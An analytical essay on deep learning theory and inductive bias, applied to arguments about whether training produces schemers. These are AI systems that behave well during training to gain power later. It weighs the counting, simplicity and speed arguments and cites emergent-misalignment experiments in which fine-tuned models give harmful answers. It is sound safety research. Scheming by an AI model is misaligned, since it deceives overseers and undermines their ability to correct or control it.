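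In the LessWrong post *Quick Paper Review*, a reviewer thought that even complete success in learning mechanics would fall short of a scientific theory of deep learning, because the program doesn't try to find the algorithm that any particular network has learned. The reviewer also thought that the program had so far mainly explained facts people already knew. The clearest exception was the theory of how to set learning rates as networks grow, though the reviewer noted that people can also derive such rules by experiment or from toy models.

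A commenter replied that the failure of sophisticated theory to explain much about large language models suggests that the important structure is in the data. The reviewer answered that generalization also depends on the inductive bias of the network and its training, and asked why a theory of data should be any more useful.

The objection about scope is correct, and grokking illustrates it. To isolate the general circuit for modular addition, Varma and colleagues relied on earlier interpretability work, which had found that networks solve the task with trigonometric functions. They would not have known what to measure from a theory of training alone. But this only counts against a theory that claims to cover everything, and Simon and colleagues don't claim that. Whether the objection about usefulness holds depends on what one wants. Jeffares and van der Schaar, who are skeptical of bespoke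 explanations, point out that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings have so far failed. But they credit research on grokking with exposing the numerical problem in softmax, and they want researchers to put more effort into reconciling competing explanations.

Three days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the reviewer partly retracted the criticism. The reviewer had credited much of the work on mean-field theory and the scaling of wide networks to the brilliance of one researcher, Greg Yang, but now thought it formed a real tradition, with cumulative progress and predictions that experiments had confirmed.

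The retraction did not cover the claim that there will be a theory of why overparameterized networks generalize, why particular architectures work and which features networks learn. The reviewer thought the mean-field literature and the puzzles raised by Zhang and colleagues and by Nagarajan and Kolter concern "very different questions in very different regimes", and named Rubin and colleagues' paper on grokking as the closest the literature had come to addressing those puzzles. If the reviewer is right, the mean-field tradition's successes are compatible with the other theories mainly because they do not answer the central question about generalization.

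## Which theory of inductive bias arguments about AI goals need

Why training ends at one perfect fit rather than another also matters for predicting the goals of future AI systems. A system that does everything its developers want during training might have the goals they intended, or it might have some other goal and behave well because it expects this to bring it more power later. Joe Carlsmith calls the second kind of system a schemer in *Scheming AIs* (2023).

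Evan Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, points out that these systems behave the same way in training, so which one appears depends on inductive bias. His analogy is a network that learns to separate blue examples of one shape from red examples of another. Color and shape predict the labels equally well, but when the experimenter swaps the colors, the network always classifies by color.

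Hubinger's best guess was that training would produce schemers by default. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system that understands its own situation and was trained with standard methods. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put it at perhaps 0.1% or less. Much of this disagreement is about what training favors.

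### Three arguments and their premises

The counting argument, in the version Carlsmith calls strict, goes roughly like this:

1. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, such as the intended goal or reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behavior now serves nearly all of them.
3. So more possible schemers than non-schemers do well in training.
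4. Training is about equally likely to produce any of the systems that do well.
5. So training will probably produce a schemer.

Premise 4 is the claim about inductive bias, and people often leave it unstated. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives a general form of it, in which the more numerous outcome is more likely "absent any strong reason" to expect the other. Carlsmith doesn't fully accept premise 4. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we can't infer much about where Bob ate if he might prefer Mexican food. Carlsmith relies on a "hazy" version, in which the many ways of ending up a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously but don't establish a specific probability.

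The simplicity argument assumes that every system that does well on hard enough tasks needs about the same model of the world and the same ability to plan, so the systems differ mainly in their goals. The intended goal is complicated, while a schemer can have the simplest long-term goal there is, so if training favors simple systems, it favors schemers. Hubinger adds that the intended goal gets more complex as developers ask for more, but a schemer's goal doesn't have to.

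The speed argument, by contrast, is a reason to expect non-schemers. A schemer has to work out that good behavior serves its goal and keep checking when to stop behaving well. A non-schemer can skip this reasoning. Training therefore favors non-schemers if it favors systems that compute less, or if the extra reasoning uses up computation that the task needs.

### What the counting argument counts

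Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Many more functions overfit than generalize, because a function that overfits can give any output on new inputs. One of their examples is a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so more than $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit the training data. A function drawn at random from these would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each new problem right, but trained networks do generalize on this task.

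They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every outcome equal probability when there is no reason to favor any. Its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Someone who divides them into "the system schemes" and "it doesn't" gets a 50% probability of scheming.

Commenters on the essay, including Hubinger, replied that one should count programs or weight settings, not functions. Suppose a program has 20,000 bits, and any bits it doesn't use can take any value. If addition takes 1,000 bits, then $2^{19{,}000}$ programs add. A table of the 992 training answers takes about 14,200 bits, so only about $2^{5{,}800}$ programs memorize. The programs that add all compute the same function, and those that memorize can compute a huge number of different functions, but there are about $2^{13{,}200}$ times as many programs that add. Counted this way, most programs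 that fit the data generalize, so the parody fails.

The reply rescues counting from the parody, but it also changes the argument about goals. One commenter called counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin. Another asked what work the counting still does once simplicity sets the weights, and a short calculation suggests that it does very little. Suppose each extra bit halves a system's probability, and that specifying the intended goal takes $h$ bits. That goal then has a weight of $2^{-h}$. The weights of all possible goals add up to at most 1, however many goals there are. If turning a goal into a reason for scheming takes $s$ extra bits of machinery, then

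$$\frac{\text{weight of all schemers}}{\text{weight of the intended goal}}\le 2^{\,h-s}.$$

The number of goals no longer matters, only whether $h$ is larger than $s$. Hubinger's assumption that all the systems share the same planning machinery makes $s$ close to zero. Carlsmith thinks a schemer's extra reasoning might need extra parameters. He also argues that $h$ is probably small, because any capable system will already represent concepts like honesty and only has to point to them. Even among $2^{50}$ concepts, an efficient pointer takes at most 50 bits on average.

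Hubinger says developers are some number of bits "underwater", and that 10 bits would be easy to overcome but 10,000 would not. If Carlsmith's estimate is right, and the intended goal is a single concept that the system already has, the number is at most about 50 bits. Carlsmith suggests that even 100 bits might take little training to overcome, since 100 gradient updates could each halve the remaining possibilities.

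A function's program length doesn't determine how much volume it occupies in weight space. The dispute about Kolmogorov complexity showed that a simple function can have a tiny volume. Counting by volume also assumes that training samples functions in proportion to their volume, which experiments on small networks only partly support.

A third choice is to count the starting weights from which training leads to a schemer, much as Scherlis and Belrose proposed for behaviors in general. But nobody can calculate what share of all starting weights these are without a theory of training dynamics, so this approach gives the counting argument no independent support.

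### Which simplicity, and how much speed

Carlsmith complains that discussions of this topic are often vague about simplicity, and he distinguishes several notions of it. Hubinger mostly means the length of a program that expresses the network's algorithm. Carlsmith prefers the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm, because a network can use the parameters it saves to get more reward.

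A different notion can reverse the conclusion. Belrose and Pope argue that networks are biased toward low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. A schemer has to change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape, so this bias should make scheming less likely. But the argument seems to skip a step when applied to language models. Adding the word "not" to a question changes few characters but can reverse the right answer, and language models learn to respond to it. The bias would have to apply to the model's internal representation of its situation, and evidence about raw inputs doesn't establish that.

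Carlsmith raises another problem. Networks may generalize well because they are biased toward simple functions and real-world patterns are simple. This would explain why training favors a simple model of the world, but not why it would favor a simple goal, since there is no true goal for it to match. Simplicity arguments can also lead to odd predictions. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a system trained only on collecting gold coins might end up with that goal. Carlsmith is skeptical of this prediction.

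Hubinger accepts that schemers are slower but doubts that speed will help much, because he thinks a strong bias toward speed makes networks generalize badly. His evidence is double descent, where the smallest model that can fit the training data has the worst test error. This evidence is weak because a well-chosen penalty usually removes the peak in test error. It also concerns the number of parameters, which is closer to what Carlsmith means by simplicity than to running time. If double descent counted against a preference for speed, it would count at least as much against his version of the simplicity argument.

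Carlsmith thinks the extra computation that scheming requires outweighs the benefit of a schemer's simpler goal, and he supports this with a toy calculation. Suppose 1% of a trillion-parameter model represents 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Not having to represent one such concept saves a millionth of the parameters. If the model has up to 10,000 serial steps per input and a schemer's decision to behave well takes ten, scheming uses a thousandth of the computation. He says it is unclear how relevant this is to real systems. One difficulty is that the calculation compares a share of parameters with a share of computation, and we don't know how training trades one against the other.

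SLT would quantify the tradeoff between a lower learning coefficient and a higher loss. Suppose a schemer's extra reasoning raises its average loss by 0.0001, but its learning coefficient $\lambda$ is 10 lower than a non-schemer's. By the free-energy formula, the posterior favors the schemer while $0.0001n<10\log n$, which holds up to about 1.4 million examples. Beyond that, it favors the non-schemer. If the model has spare computation and the extra reasoning doesn't affect its loss, the schemer keeps its advantage at every $n$. In SLT, therefore, speed matters only if it affects the loss. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured $\lambda$ for a goal, and the calculation also assumes that SGD follows the posterior.

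Simon Pepin Lehalleur and other SLT researchers made the general case for this kind of analysis in the 2025 position paper *You Are What You Eat*. They argued that two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their outputs differently, and so generalize differently. They want a theory of how structure in the data shapes structure in the network. We could use such a theory to test premises about goals, but their argument for developing it isn't evidence for or against those premises.

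### When the route matters

All of these calculations describe only where training ends, not the path it takes. Hubinger also considers a world of high path dependence, in which similar training runs can produce very different models. His scenario for that world focuses on the order in which a system learns things. The system first picks up rough goals that correlate with the intended one, and later comes to understand its own training. At that point, making its goals accurate would take many small steps with diminishing returns, while making them long-term is one simple change that immediately gives the system a reason to do exactly what training rewards.

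This argument assumes that gradient descent follows the shortest, steepest path to higher reward, and that the system's goals are still inaccurate when the system comes to understand its training. It does not require counting goals or assuming a preference for simple ones. If the goals are already accurate by then, becoming a schemer would not improve performance. Carlsmith also questions whether a series of small changes, each improving reward, could turn a non-schemer into a schemer. Settling this would require a theory of learning dynamics, and existing theories predict the order of learning only for simple cases such as deep linear networks.

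Hubinger saw evidence for both high and low path dependence and leaned slightly toward low. His evidence for high path dependence was that copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalized very differently. His evidence for low path dependence was grokking and the work of Mingard and colleagues, where SGD and random sampling found similar functions. Both of these last two findings look less clear now, because whether a network groks can depend on its dataset, its output scale and even its number format, and SGD departs from random sampling in several experiments.

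The premises therefore change with the theory behind them:

| If training... | Counting argument | Simplicity argument | Speed argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples functions uniformly | Premise 4 holds, but networks would not generalize | Has no force | Has no force |
| Samples weights by volume | Needs the total volume of schemers, not their number | Holds if simpler goals have larger volumes | Holds only if slower algorithms have smaller volumes |
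| Follows the Bayesian posterior, as in SLT | Needs the posterior probability of schemers | Holds if "simple" means low $\lambda$ and schemers have it | Works through the loss |
| Stays in the lazy regime after pretraining | Must ignore goals that pretrained features can't express | Holds if "simple" means close to the pretrained function | Works through the loss |
| Depends strongly on its path | Needs the share of starting points that lead to schemers | Matters if training finds simple goals first | Matters if extra reasoning slows improvement along the way |

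### Narrow fine-tuning and broad misbehavior

Experiments on language models offer some evidence about which kind of solution training tends to find. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure computer code and found that it gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A model could fit the same data by writing insecure code and otherwise behaving as before, which leaves open why training changes its behavior more broadly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, but says its cause is contested.

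*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues that found the broad solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. In the lazy regime, gradient descent selects the fit that needs the smallest change to the weights, which is one kind of efficiency. A solution that is stable in the sense of tolerating small changes to its weights has a low estimated $\lambda$. The finding therefore fits either theory, and choosing between them would require a case where the two measures disagree.

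Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also looked for path dependence. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. If the training path mattered, one run might have fitted the training data as well as the others but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong case of this, and the largest apparent differences shrank as they collected more answers. This is modest evidence for low path dependence, because it covers one model and one dataset, and every run started from the same pretrained model. The researchers also note that the runs might have reached different solutions that all misbehave.

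Another of their results resembles what kernel theory describes, where training on one input changes the output on another depending on how similar the two inputs are. Fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activations in similar directions for training prompts and test prompts. The more the activations for the two sets of prompts had overlapped before fine-tuning, the more alike the shifts were at the last prompt token. This is a correlation, and the researchers didn't measure the neural tangent kernel, but a theory of lazy fine-tuning would predict a similar pattern.

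Several accounts of emergent misalignment appeal to what the model learned in pretraining. On the persona account, a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of people, and fine-tuning on bad examples makes it more likely to imitate a toxic one. Other researchers think fine-tuning partly erases earlier safety training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, and even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment. The persona account doesn't obviously predict this, while lost safety training could explain it. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, so the content of the answers also matters.

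They also found that the model's activations before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the question-to-question variation in how harmful its answers were afterward. What the model learned earlier evidently affects the result but doesn't fully determine it.

If the persona account is right, it changes the space of goals in the counting argument. The likely goals would be those of characters that appear often in human writing, and most of the strange goals a schemer could have would get very little weight. This wouldn't rule out scheming, because some of those characters are deceitful.

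The measurements are also uncertain. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the measured amount of misalignment changes substantially when researchers rescore identical answers with a different judge or threshold, and the usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Because these models misbehave openly after training on bad examples, the experiments show how behavior spreads beyond the training data but don't test whether a model would behave well in order to gain power.

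### Long reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Most theory and experiments on inductive bias assume a fixed set of examples. A reinforcement learner's own actions determine what it sees next, so SLT's theorems about $n$ independent examples don't directly apply.

Belrose and Pope mention a Bayesian result that does. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by a KL divergence. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives to an output $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy is

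$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with reward in place of the log-likelihood. If two outputs receive the same reward, training leaves their relative probability unchanged, so tendencies from pretraining can persist. If one receives 1 more unit of reward than the other and $\beta=0.1$, its relative probability rises by a factor of about 22,000. Large enough differences in reward can therefore override the character the model started with.

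But the formula gives a distribution over outputs, not over weights. A schemer and a non-schemer that give the same outputs in training have the same $\pi$ there, so the formula doesn't determine which one training produces. It also describes the best policy, which training may not find. An algorithm that learns from its own attempts can hardly reinforce an action it almost never tries, which may be one reason Hubinger considers path dependence especially common in reinforcement learning. He notes that training runs with identical setups sometimes learn the task and sometimes learn almost nothing.

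A small experiment by Langosco and colleagues, raised by a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, shows both the value and the limits of simple cases. An agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level. It learned to go right and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this. A vast number of strange goals would also have fitted those episodes, so the result is evidence against giving every possible goal equal weight.

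Another commenter replied that this agent was far too simple to scheme. Varied training can correct its goal because a wrong goal lowers its reward. A system that understands its training could earn the same reward with almost any long-term goal, so more varied episodes would no longer distinguish between those goals. Carlsmith makes the related point that before a system understands its situation, training penalizes schemer-like goals whenever they reduce reward. Results from small agents are most relevant to this early period.
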